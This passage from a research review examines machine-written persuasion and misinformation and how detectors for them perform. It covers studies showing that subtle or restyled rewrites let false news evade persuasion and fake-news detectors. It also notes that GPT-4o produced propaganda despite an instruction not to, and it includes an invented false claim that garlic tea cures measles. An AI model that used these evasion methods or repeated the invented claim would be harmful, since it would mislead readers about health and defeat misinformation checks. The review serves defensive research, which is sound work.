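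The researchers tested whether 17 features predicted which article in each pair readers chose. Only one had a statistically significant link with persuasiveness. Readers were more likely to prefer the model's article when it made fewer appeals to authority than its partner. With 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. The other features, including evidence, certainty and reading grade, did not help predict readers' choices. This weakens the idea that counting such features can show how persuasive a text is.

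In their own explanations, the readers said that the models' articles got to the point, sounded professional, cited several reputable organisations and stayed calm, whereas some of the human-written articles seemed "angry" or "accusatory". They also found the models' language easier to follow, although it scored as harder on the readability formulas.

Some of this professionalism was superficial. The researchers note that models tend to cite reputable sources even when the citations are wrong or do not exist. The models also failed to recognise at least 6% of the false claims as false. Since each model wrote its article to fit its own verdict, some of the "corrections" in the full collection presumably defended the misinformation.

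### Emotion or information?

If emotional wording makes machine-written health text persuasive, a detector that counts emotional words measures something relevant. The best evidence for this comes from GPT-3's vaccine messages. Karinshak and colleagues found that words about risk made up 5.8% of GPT-3's messages and 1.9% of the CDC's, or about three risk words per message against one, and that readers preferred GPT-3's. But each set had only ten messages, the sets differed in other ways, and their overall emotional tone was not significantly different. The researchers suggest that GPT-3's more casual style may have contributed to the preference.

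Warmth is another kind of emotional appeal. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) examined people's opinions of a WHO chatbot called Florence. People who felt an emotional connection with it were more likely to think the WHO was committed to dialogue, and people who thought so were more likely to intend to get vaccinated. This was not a trial, so the link could mean that people who already trust the WHO like its chatbot. People can also feel connected to a chatbot for reasons other than emotional words.

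The HPV trial gives a reason to doubt that warmth matters much. Parents rated the usual-style chatbot as more empathetic than the leaflets, yet it persuaded them no better. The leaflets contained a great deal of evidence-based information but could not respond to what parents said.

Other evidence also suggests that information persuades people. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, a review of 47 randomised trials of COVID-19 vaccine messages found that simply telling people about the vaccine's safety or efficacy persuaded them to get vaccinated. The review covered vaccine messages in general, not just machine-written ones. In the HPV trial, the usual-style chatbot averaged 821 words per conversation and had a larger immediate effect than the conversational one, which averaged 373. However, the 3.7-point difference in effect may be due to chance,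 and the chatbots also differed in tone. The leaflets, at 589 to 680 words, did at least as well as the usual-style chatbot, so more words did not always produce a larger effect.

Sehgal and colleagues also had a smaller model rate the use of 23 persuasive strategies in 449 of the conversations. Parents whose conversations leaned towards evidence-based information reported higher intentions to vaccinate afterwards than those whose conversations leaned towards personalised empathy. References to trusted experts and to herd immunity, the protection a community gets when most people are immune, were also associated with higher intentions.

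The chatbot's empathy may not have caused the lower intentions. The parents helped steer the conversations, so a mother who was firmly against the vaccine may have drawn more sympathy from the chatbot, and her low score at the end would then have nothing to do with that sympathy. The analysis also placed information and empathy at opposite ends of one scale, so it is unclear whether information helped or empathy did harm. Affirmation, in which the chatbot acknowledges a parent's efforts or strengths, was associated with higher intentions, which does not fit the idea that warmth backfires.

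Information is therefore the better-supported explanation, but these health experiments did not test it directly. A direct test would assign the kind of appeal at random. Orchinik and Rand (2026) did this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, where GPT-4.1 used either facts or emotional appeals to change the views of 1,992 Americans on housing policy. They mainly tested whether a warning would protect people, but the same design with a vaccine chatbot could help show which explanation is right.

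Even if information is what persuades readers, it doesn't have to be correct. Readers in the fact-checking study gave credit for reputable references without having to check them. False messages can include references too, as some of GPT-3's COVID-19 misinformation did.

### What a detector would flag

A detector that looked for fear, urgency and exclamation marks would flag a broadly accurate vaccine message and pass a false one. Karinshak and colleagues printed an example of each, both written by GPT-3. The accurate message warns that the coronavirus can cause "life-threatening pneumonia" and death, and urges people at risk to get vaccinated "today!", though it overstates the vaccine's ability to stop the virus from spreading. The false message calmly explains that the weakened viruses in a nasal spray vaccine against COVID-19 cannot cause illness. It says American regulators have approved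 the spray, but there was no such vaccine.

The averages point the same way. *Synthetic Lies* and the study by Karinshak and colleagues both used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count to measure the share of words about risk:

| Text | Words about risk |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's vaccine messages | 5.78% |
| CDC vaccine messages | 1.88% |
| GPT-3's COVID-19 misinformation | 1.36% |
| Human COVID-19 misinformation | 0.82% |

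A detector that treated a high rate of risk words as a sign of misinformation would be more likely to flag the CDC's vaccine messages than GPT-3's falsehoods. The comparison is rough, because the vaccine messages are few and short and the two teams may have used different versions of the program. Still, the order makes sense, since a vaccine message has to mention the danger the vaccine prevents, while a rumour about a miracle cure can be positive. The program also counts risk words used to reassure, such as "risk" in GPT-3's phrase about vaccination, "can decrease your risk of getting sick".

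Accurate persuasive text shares some markers with pandemic misinformation, which makes the markers less useful for finding falsehoods. The shared markers also do not form a consistent pattern. The model-written corrections of false claims were calm, used many words for reasoning, and were a little less certain than the fact-checkers' corrections. A detector that looks for fear words would probably miss a false article written in the same style.

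Appeals to experts and evidence appear both in GPT-3's misinformation and in the HPV chatbot's accurate answers, so a persuasion detector that reliably recognised these techniques would flag both.

A platform could label persuasive machine-written text instead of removing it. In two political experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, Orchinik and Rand warned some participants that a language model can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning, which did not require anyone to spot markers in the text, cut the model's influence by about 48%. It worked about as well when it did not mention which side the model would argue for, and it had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

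Such a warning would probably also weaken honest vaccine messages, although Orchinik and Rand did not test any. In the study by Karinshak and colleagues, the AI label eliminated the advantage that GPT-3's messages had over the CDC's. Checking claims takes more work than counting words, but it would have shown that the HPV chatbot's answers were accurate and that the nasal spray did not exist.

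## Detecting persuasive text that a model was told to make obvious or subtle

A persuasion detector flags honest and dishonest messages alike, but it could still help select texts for fact-checking if it found persuasion reliably. Its reliability depends heavily on what the model was asked to write. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had language models produce several versions of the same persuasive texts and tested detectors on each version. The detectors caught almost all the texts when a model had simply been asked to be persuasive, but they missed far more when it had been asked to be subtle.

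### Four versions of each text

The researchers started with human-written texts that already had labels for whether they were persuasive. These were news articles in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian, posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all now well behind the best) wrote four versions of each persuasive text:

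- a paraphrase with the same meaning and the same degree of persuasion
- a subtle version with the same meaning but less noticeable persuasion
- an intensified version with the same meaning and stronger persuasion
- an open-ended version, which the model wrote freely from a neutral one-sentence summary

The resulting collection, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English ones and agreed that 88% were true to the source, persuasive and in line with the instructions. Most of the failures were small factual changes.

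The same four models then served as detectors, answering yes or no to whether each text contained persuasion. They had a definition of persuasion, a list of six broad strategies, and instructions to answer "no" when unsure, but no examples.

| Version | Average change in F1 from human-written persuasion |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.67% lower |
| Open-ended | 9.75% higher |
| Intensified | 5.33% higher |
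| Subtle | 20.42% lower |

These are relative changes in the English scores, averaged over four detectors and three sources. The other five languages showed the same pattern.

### What the detectors caught

The averages don't show how many texts the detectors missed, but the detailed scores make it possible to work this out. Each test combined 500 persuasive texts with the same 500 non-persuasive ones, so a detector's number of wrong flags never changed within a source. F1 is then 2 × caught ÷ (caught + wrong flags + 500). On open-ended news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini had an F1 of exactly 0.8969 for three different generators, which suggests that it caught all 500 each time. That implies 115 wrong flags. With this number, its other scores for English news all correspond to whole numbers of texts, so the inference is very likely right. The same method works for the other detectors:

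| Detector, English news | Non-persuasive texts wrongly flagged | Human persuasion caught | Paraphrases caught | Subtle versions caught | Intensified versions caught | Open-ended versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 66% | 31% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 73% | 38% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 82% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 89% | 71% | 97% | 100% |

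GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 31% of the subtle persuasive texts and 23% of the non-persuasive ones, which is not much better than flagging texts at random. Gemma and Gemini detected more of the subtle texts, but they wrongly flagged between a third and a half of the non-persuasive ones. A platform could hardly rely on any of these detectors alone. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) also reports only moderate results for language models that identify persuasion strategies without being given examples.

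On arguments from Reddit's ChangeMyView, the detectors could barely separate persuasive from non-persuasive texts, even when all the texts were human-written. Gemini flagged 98% of the persuasive texts and 95% of the non-persuasive ones, and GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 81% and 80%. Everyone on ChangeMyView is trying to persuade somebody, so the "non-persuasive" label presumably marks arguments that failed, which a detector can't identify by looking for persuasive technique.

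Subtle rewriting lowered F1 by only 5% to 21% on Reddit, because the detectors were already performing close to chance there. On English news, where they had worked better, F1 fell by about 28% on average.

### Why asking for persuasion makes it obvious

Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that models overuse explicit persuasive cues when they write freely or try to strengthen a text. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is plausible. In the open-ended condition, the model starts from a neutral sentence and has to add all the persuasion itself. Commands, praise and alarm are the easiest ways to make the text recognisably persuasive. A human author who wants to win an argument does not need readers to recognise the persuasion.

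The design of the experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The generators received the same definition of persuasion and list of six strategies as the detectors. A model working from this list would produce text that another model with the list could recognise, so the perfect detection of open-ended texts may not carry over to other requests.

Separate evidence that models overdo rhetoric comes from Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*. They took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and had three models write a propaganda article and a neutral article about each. A detector trained on human-written news classified 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda articles as propaganda, along with 99% of Mistral Small 3's and 77% of Llama 3.1's. It also put 0%, 25% and 14% of their neutral articles in that class. A second set of classifiers counted particular techniques, five of which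 were reliable enough to compare with human propaganda:

| Technique | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded (strongly emotional) language | More than humans | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride) | About 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as much | About twice as much | No clear difference |
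| Name-calling | Similar | About half as much | About a third as much |

The models generally used more emotional language and hyperbole than human propagandists did, but two of them used fewer insults. The instructions asked for an extreme position and an urgent, passionate tone, so these results don't show how the models write without such instructions. The counts are per article, so differences in length could explain part of the gap.

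Asking a model to be subtle reverses the result because the model then changes the same cues that the detectors rely on. It can keep the claim and the direction of the argument while replacing a command with a statement or an assertion with a suggestion. The same four models wrote both the most obvious and the least obvious texts, so the cues are better evidence of what a model was asked to do than of which model wrote the text.

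Models also persuade when nobody has asked them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that in everyday conversations they do this mostly through logical appeals and framing (choosing which aspects to stress). A detector tuned to commands and alarming language would probably miss much of this persuasion.

### Persuasive style or machine style?

Modzelewski and colleagues measured 196 features of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation to find out how the models' texts differed from human persuasion. They compared each English text with its human original, using 1,500 pairs for every combination of model and version. They measured the differences with paired Cohen's d, which is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.92 means the model's text has the higher value in about 82% of pairs.

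| Version | Typical differences from the human originals |
|---|---|
| All four | More varied content words, less repetition, fewer function words such as "the" and "of", fewer inverted sentences |
| Intensified | More comparative and superlative adverbs |
| Subtle | More use of "might", more plain statements |
| Open-ended | More commands and infinitives |

The researchers warn that they did not try to separate the features of persuasion from general differences between human and machine writing. They compared only persuasive texts, and separating the two would also require non-persuasive texts by the same models.

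Still, comparing the four versions hints at which features reflect persuasion rather than machine style. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the ratio of different words to total words had a d of 0.92 in paraphrases, 0.94 in subtle versions, 1.09 in intensified versions and 1.08 in open-ended ones. The ratio probably reflects machine style, since its d changed so little between subtle and intensified persuasion. Commands may be a better marker of persuasion. They were among the strongest features of open-ended texts by all four models, with a d of up to 1.25, but not of GPT-4.1 Mini's other versions.

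The varied vocabulary is surprising, because Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey found that machine-written text usually has a narrower vocabulary than human writing. Length explains some of this variety in the open-ended texts, which averaged 60 words in English against 117 for the human texts. It doesn't explain the variety in the paraphrases, which averaged 111 words. A model may avoid repeating words within a passage but reuse the same ones across many passages. A narrow vocabulary was the most consistent marker of human misinformation, and paraphrasing a text with a model could weaken that marker.

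Text rewritten to make its persuasion harder to detect can still be recognizable as machine-written. Using the same features, the team trained classifiers to tell GPT-4.1 Mini's texts from the human originals. They were 74% to 76% accurate on paraphrases, 84% to 87% on subtle versions and 97% to 98% on open-ended texts, where guessing would give 50%. The subtle versions were therefore easier to identify as machine-written than the plain paraphrases. But this was an easy test for an authorship detector, because the classifiers had trained on text from the same model and kind of rewriting, and nobody had asked the model to sound human.

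### Neither health messages nor readers' minds

None of Persuaficial's sources is a collection of health messages, though individual texts may mention health. This matters because political news and health advice use different persuasion techniques. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) reports how often each technique appears in the training data for the collection that supplied Persuaficial's news texts. Loaded language makes up 22% of the labelled examples, appeals to fear 5%, and appeals to authority 3%. A vaccine message that cites doctors and warns of a disease relies on the two rarer techniques.

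The classifier that Jose and colleagues trained to find appeals to fear sometimes flagged factual reports about earthquakes, and their classifier for loaded language flagged a sentence about sugar prices "languishing". An accurate warning about measles deaths could easily cause the same kind of mistake.

Modzelewski and colleagues had annotators check texts for persuasion and for following the instructions, and almost 98% of those texts passed. If the annotators checked equal numbers of each version, at least nine in ten of the subtle texts they checked must have passed, even if every failure was a subtle text. So the detectors were probably missing persuasion that trained people could find. But the study did not measure whether the subtle versions changed anybody's mind, and a text can contain a persuasion technique without convincing its readers.

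The closest evidence comes from shopping experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book after talking to an openly persuasive chatbot, compared with 40.7% after talking to one that concealed its intent and 22.4% after an ordinary search.

### Using persuasion to look for falsehood

An earlier paper by an overlapping team treats persuasion as a clue to whether a text is true. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025), in *PCoT*, propose a method called Persuasion-Augmented Chain of Thought, which turns a general-purpose language model into a veracity detector in two steps:

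1. The model reads a text along with definitions of six persuasion strategies and the techniques that belong to each. For every strategy, it answers whether the text uses it and explains why.
2. The model reads the text again together with its own analysis, then decides whether the text is disinformation.

The measles post from the start of this reference shows what the first step might produce. "Book today" is a *call*, which urges people to act. The appeals to doctors' authority and to parents' fear both count as *justification*. The model might also label "begging" as *manipulative wording*. In the second step, the model still has to classify the post as true or false, using the knowledge it gained in training and whether similar texts are usually true.

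The researchers tested five models on five collections, two of them about COVID-19. (They use "disinformation" for all misleading content, including falsehoods spread by mistake.) PCoT raised the average F1 from 0.711 to 0.815. The gain was larger for articles (0.715 to 0.842) than for social media posts (0.700 to 0.758).

Knowledge of particular strategies accounts for only part of the improvement. A simpler version, with a general definition of persuasion but no list of strategies, averaged about 0.79 and achieved roughly three-quarters of the gain. Doing both steps at once gave 0.765. Much of the benefit may come from making the model analyse a text before it judges it. A useful control would be an equally long analysis of something unrelated to persuasion.

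#### Why finding persuasion is not enough

Averaged over the five models, the first step found at least one strategy in 92% of disinformation and 72% of credible texts. About 35% of the test texts were disinformation, so 1,000 of them would divide roughly like this:

| | At least one strategy | No strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 322 | 28 | 350 |
| Credible | 468 | 182 | 650 |
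| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

A disinformation detector that flagged every text with a persuasion strategy would be right for 322 of the 790 texts it flagged (41%), compared with 35% if it flagged texts at random. If only 1% of texts were disinformation, little more than 1% of its flags would be right. The absence of a strategy is more informative in this sample, since only 28 of the 210 texts without one (13%) are disinformation.

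The type of strategy helps much more. The next table shows the correlation between each strategy and the true label, averaged over the five models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the strategy appeared in all the disinformation and in no credible text, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Strategy | What it includes | Average correlation with disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, exaggeration, deliberate vagueness | 0.57 |
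| Attack on reputation | Name-calling, casting doubt on someone's character | 0.48 |
| Simplification | A single cause for a complex problem, false choices | 0.46 |
| Distraction | Changing the subject, misrepresenting an opponent | 0.26 |
| Call | Slogans, claims that the time to act has come | 0.03 |
| Justification | Appeals to authority, fear, values or popularity | −0.07 |

If the models found manipulative wording in 35% of all texts, the same as the share of disinformation, then a value of 0.57 would mean that flagging those texts catches about 72% of the disinformation and wrongly flags about 15% of the credible texts. That is far better than flagging every text that contains any persuasion.

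The strategies in the bottom two rows, whose techniques also appear in honest vaccine messages, hardly separated disinformation from credible text. Each average covers a whole strategy, though, so fear alone could still be a useful sign.

There are also reasons for some caution about the stronger correlations. A model needs information about the subject to classify an argument as *over*simplified, so its first step may already include a judgment about whether the argument is true. In some of the collections, the credible and misleading articles come from different outlets, so loaded language may partly be a marker of the outlet.

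#### When the model finds no persuasion

PCoT's average F1 was 0.392 on texts where its first step found no persuasion strategy, compared with 0.847 on the rest. Some of this gap exists because disinformation is much rarer in the first group. A detector that caught 85% of disinformation and wrongly flagged 11% of credible texts in both groups would have an F1 of about 0.85 where a strategy was found and 0.66 where none was. The remaining gap suggests that falsehoods without obvious persuasion are harder for the method to catch.

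The Persuaficial results make this a serious weakness, because a subtle rewrite could move a false text into the group where PCoT does worst without changing the claim. This is still a prediction, since Modzelewski and colleagues evaluated PCoT on existing articles and posts, not on versions rewritten by models. They suggest that fact-checking becomes more important when a text contains no persuasion.

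### Training a model to use less rhetoric

A developer could also try to prevent a model from writing propaganda. Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to be factual and not produce propaganda, but when the user asked for propaganda, the detector still classified 99% of the model's articles as propaganda. Some other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the original request without this instruction.

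The researchers then compared three methods of giving Llama 3.1 further training on propaganda and neutral articles about the same claims. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer the neutral article in each pair. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both in one process. Afterwards, they asked each version for propaganda about 250 claims not in the training data.

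| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

These reductions are large, and human annotators confirmed the best result, which came from the ORPO version. Two annotators who did not see the detector's labels checked 50 of its articles. One classed 49 as non-propaganda, and the other classed all 50 that way. The model had therefore not merely learned to evade the detector, at least on this kind of request.

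The experiment measured propaganda and rhetoric in news articles, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the trained model would refuse to spread falsehoods. Jose and colleagues also didn't check whether the model could still write a good appeal for an honest cause. The training might make the model less useful to a health department that wants a forceful vaccine reminder, and somebody who wants propaganda could choose a model without this training.

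## False news rewritten in the style of trusted outlets

A false-news detector that relies on style may misclassify a false tabloid story rewritten in a calm tone, or a true story written like a tabloid. Researchers can measure both errors by changing an article's style while trying to keep its claims the same.

### True and false text from the same model

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that stylometry, the measurement of writing style, can reveal whether a machine wrote a text but not whether the person using the machine was honest.

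In one experiment, researchers had Grover, a language model trained on news, answer questions about CNN articles. People discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The true answers represented text from an honest user who keeps only a writing assistant's correct suggestions, and the false answers represented text from a dishonest user who keeps only its errors. In another experiment, a program changed the meaning of New York Times articles by adding and deleting "not" and "no". The researchers trained Grover's detector on examples of each task.

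| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole articles by a machine or by people | 94% |
| Human-written articles with or without a machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| Answers by a machine or by people | 83% |
| True or false answers by the same machine | 71% |
| Original articles or copies with ten changed negations | 65% |
| Original articles or copies with two changed negations | 53% |

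The detector could spot a single machine-written sentence but was much worse at judging truth, and its 71% accuracy at that task overstates its ability. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer. A program that looked only at length was 56% accurate. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

The negation test was a less fair measure of the detector. Schuster and colleagues examined altered articles that human readers had mistaken for originals and found that the added negation had changed the meaning of only 60% of them, so some of the articles labeled false were probably still true.

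The test with answers is better evidence, although it is an extreme case. Grover wrote all the answers in the same way before the user chose which ones to keep, so the user's honesty could not have affected the wording. Dishonestly keeping a writing assistant's mistakes leaves no trace in the text, whereas asking outright for misinformation can leave traces such as the vague phrases in *Beyond Belief*.

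### The same news in another outlet's style

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite real news articles in the style of a tabloid and fake ones in the style of a mainstream outlet. The articles came from the test sets of three collections, each half real and half fake: PolitiFact (450 articles about politics), GossipCop (7,916 about celebrities) and LUN (7,500, with satire, hoaxes and propaganda as the fake half).

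They tried 13 existing detectors on the original and rewritten articles, then built their own, called SheepDog. The table gives the macro F1 of four of these detectors before and after the rewriting. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the original articles | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, no special training | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
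| Llama 2 13B, no special training | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

Llama 2 had the largest drop, 38 points on LUN. Its scores on the rewritten articles were well below chance, so the new style often led it to the wrong answer.

Rewriting the true articles in tabloid style may have done as much damage as disguising the fake news, which the paper's title suggests is the main danger. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with every combination of two tabloids and two mainstream outlets. For RoBERTa on LUN, changing the tabloid moved the F1 from about 0.53 to 0.69, while changing the mainstream outlet moved it by only about 0.01. Only the true articles were in tabloid style, so the 16-point difference must come from true articles that the detector wrongly flagged.

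The rewriting also changed some of the claims. GPT-3.5 compared originals with their sober rewrites and classified one as supporting the other's central claim in only 86% to 89% of cases. In one printed example, a tabloid headline says police "busted" a president's daughter, while the sober headline says only that her activities "raise concerns". Some of the detectors' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable responses to a changed story, though this is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points.

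### One false health claim in two styles

None of the three collections is specifically about health, but LUN includes a false article about cannabis oil as a treatment for cancer. RoBERTa flagged the original and accepted two rewritten versions. An invented example shows what can change in such a rewrite. Here is a false claim in tabloid style:

> Garlic tea CURES measles! Terrified parents are begging for it. Don't wait! Brew some NOW!

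And in agency style:

> Garlic tea cures measles. Concerned parents have requested the remedy, and families should prepare it without delay.

| Marker | Tabloid style | Agency style |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Reading ease | 85 | 49 |
| Grade level | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 3 | 0 |
| Words in capitals | 2 | 0 |
| Words on Sikosana and colleagues' urgency list | 1 | 0 |
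| Emotional words | "terrified", "begging" | "concerned" |
| Commands | 2 | 0 |
| Central claim | Garlic tea cures measles | Garlic tea cures measles |

A detector that associates falsehood with capitals and alarm would rate the second version as more reliable, while one that associates it with difficult prose, as the 2025 study by Sikosana and colleagues might suggest, would rate it as less reliable. Neither would flag the first four words, which are the part that could hurt somebody.

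### Training on several versions of each article

SheepDog is a RoBERTa detector with a different training method. GPT-3.5 first writes a sober and a sensational version of each training article. The detector then estimates the probability that each of the three versions is fake, and training adjusts it to reduce three penalties:

1. a penalty for misclassifying the original article
2. a penalty for giving the rewritten versions a different probability from the original
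3. a penalty for failing to predict what GPT-3.5 listed as wrong with the article, such as a lack of credible sources

The second penalty makes the detector less dependent on style. It uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two predictions. If p is the probability of a label for the original and q is its probability for a rewrite, the measure adds up p × ln(p ÷ q) for the labels "fake" and "real". Suppose the detector gives the original a 90% chance of being fake and the sober version only 30%. The penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79. If the detector gives the sober version 85%, the penalty falls to about 0.01. Exclamation marks appear in some versions but not others, so a detector that relies on them keeps incurring this penalty. It can reduce the penalty by using features that all three versions share.

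In these tests, SheepDog scored at least as high on rewritten GossipCop and LUN articles as plain RoBERTa had on the originals. On PolitiFact, it recovered about 43% of what RoBERTa had lost. Nearly all the benefit came from training on rewritten versions of articles. Without them, SheepDog scored 0.53 on rewritten LUN articles. Leaving out GPT-3.5's lists of problems lowered the score by less than a point on every collection.

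SheepDog probably looks better on LUN than it would on other datasets. LUN's test articles come from different publishers than its training articles, so a detector that had learned the training publishers' styles was at a disadvantage even before the rewriting. SheepDog's score on LUN also depended on the versions used in training. It was about 0.86 when the alarming versions were "sensational" but 0.77 when they were "emotionally triggering".

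A more basic limitation is that a detector can give all three versions the same wrong answer and incur no penalty for disagreement. SheepDog does not check claims against outside sources, so it still has to classify articles by features associated with falsehood in its training data, which may be names, topics or kinds of story. A rumour about a new disease might have none of these features.

### When detectors treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood

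A model can also rewrite true news for an honest reason, such as making it clearer. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* that detectors may then label it fake. They trained ten detectors on human-written real news, human-written fake news and fake news written by ChatGPT. The largest RoBERTa model caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fake celebrity stories and 78% of the human-written ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased real stories, the same detector wrongly flagged 76% of them. The other nine wrongly flagged between 42% and 69%.

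The training data explain much of this, because all the machine-written news in them was fake. A detector retrained on machine-written COVID-19 misinformation alone could likewise learn to treat machine authorship as a sign of falsehood.

Adding paraphrased real news to the training data cut RoBERTa's false-positive rate on such stories from 76% to 9%. The model also caught more of the human-written fake news (84%). Su and colleagues do not report how the extra training affected its accuracy on real news written by people, which may have fallen.

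Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, varied the mix of human and machine text in the training data. These are some of their results for the same RoBERTa model:

| Real news in training | Fake news in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half human, half machine | All human | Caught 80% of human fakes but 20% of machine fakes |
| Half human, half machine | All machine | Caught 26% of human fakes |
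| All machine | All human | Caught 4% of machine fakes |
| All machine | One-third machine | Caught 98% of machine fakes |

The detector learned to identify the author, which was easier than identifying false news, whenever authorship correlated with the label. If machine-written text appears only among the real news in the training data, the detector learns to classify it as real rather than false.

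Detectors trained only on human-written news had fairly similar accuracy on all four kinds of article, and the researchers recommend this training when the detector will judge familiar subjects. If the training data include machine-written news, the researchers suggest a smaller share than the detector will meet in use. For unfamiliar subjects, they recommend adding some real and fake machine-written articles, although doing so helped only a little with human-written real news. When detectors trained on celebrity news were tested on political news, accuracy on human-written real articles fell by 52 percentage points after human-only training and by 44 after training on an equal mix of all four kinds.

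### Newer attacks and defences

A detector that withstands one change of style may still fail under another. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a model to rewrite real news more negatively and fake news more positively. On PolitiFact, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.60 and SheepDog's from 0.90 to 0.78. An expert checked ten of the negative rewrites and found changed facts in three, mostly in quotations, so these changes may again explain part of the drop.

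The expert found no changed facts in ten neutral rewrites, but these also led to detection errors. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 22 of PolitiFact's fake articles in their original form, but labeled 10 of those as real after neutral rewriting. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to treat neutral articles as real. Llama's results fit that conclusion, but SheepDog labeled about 93% of GossipCop's real articles as fake after neutral rewriting.

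The AdSent detector is trained on neutral rewrites and also rewrites each new article neutrally before judging it. It scored 0.88 on PolitiFact and 0.78 on GossipCop after neutral rewriting. This is a sensible way to remove emotional markers, but a platform would have to pay to rewrite every post, and some rewrites might change the claim.

*MANTIS* (2026) extends SheepDog's approach by training on six versions of each article, which vary in outlet style, emotion and how strongly they encourage sharing. Each training step uses the version that the detector currently handles worst. The researchers measured how often at least one of three kinds of rewriting overturned a correct answer. On GossipCop, the rate fell from 8.6% with SheepDog to 5.1%. On PolitiFact, it fell by only 1.1 points, about one article in a test set of 90. These rewrites seem more faithful than the earlier ones, since human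 annotators found that 58 of 60 kept the factual claims. *FactGuard* (2025) argues that training on restyled copies does not fully remove the influence of style, and instead builds its detector around the events in an article.

A detector can be confident when it is wrong. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three small open models on SheepDog's rewritten articles. In the hardest test on LUN, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 87% to 37%, yet confidence under such attacks stayed near 95%. A platform that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would miss most of these errors.

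Singh and colleagues also found that sensational rewrites hurt detection most, while sober ones had little effect, which seems to contradict the AdSent study's results for neutral rewrites. The two teams used different rewrites, and GPT-3.5's sensational versions may have been so alike that real and fake articles became hard to separate. Such unusual text might also make the models worse at any task, not just at judging truth. It is therefore too early to say which style hurts detection most.

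There is evidence that a professional style can mislead language models about health claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test in which 20 models accepted errors more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers inserted one false recommendation into each real discharge note. The notes and conversations therefore probably contained different false claims, some of which may have been harder to recognise. A stronger test would put the same false claim in both settings.

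### Checking the claim against evidence

An alternative is to check a text's claims. Schuster and colleagues asked one volunteer to judge about 100 of Grover's answers without help and another to judge them using outside sources. The volunteer without sources had an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, and the one with sources reached 0.84. With one person in each condition, this is weak evidence of how much sources help, but it suggests that the information needed to judge the answers was outside the text.

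A program can check a text by reducing it to a claim, finding evidence about that claim and deciding whether the evidence supports it. Both versions of the garlic story reduce to "garlic tea cures measles", so capitals and calm prose no longer matter after the first step. This method also avoids treating machine authorship as a fault, and it works the same way if somebody has altered the text to pass an authorship detector.

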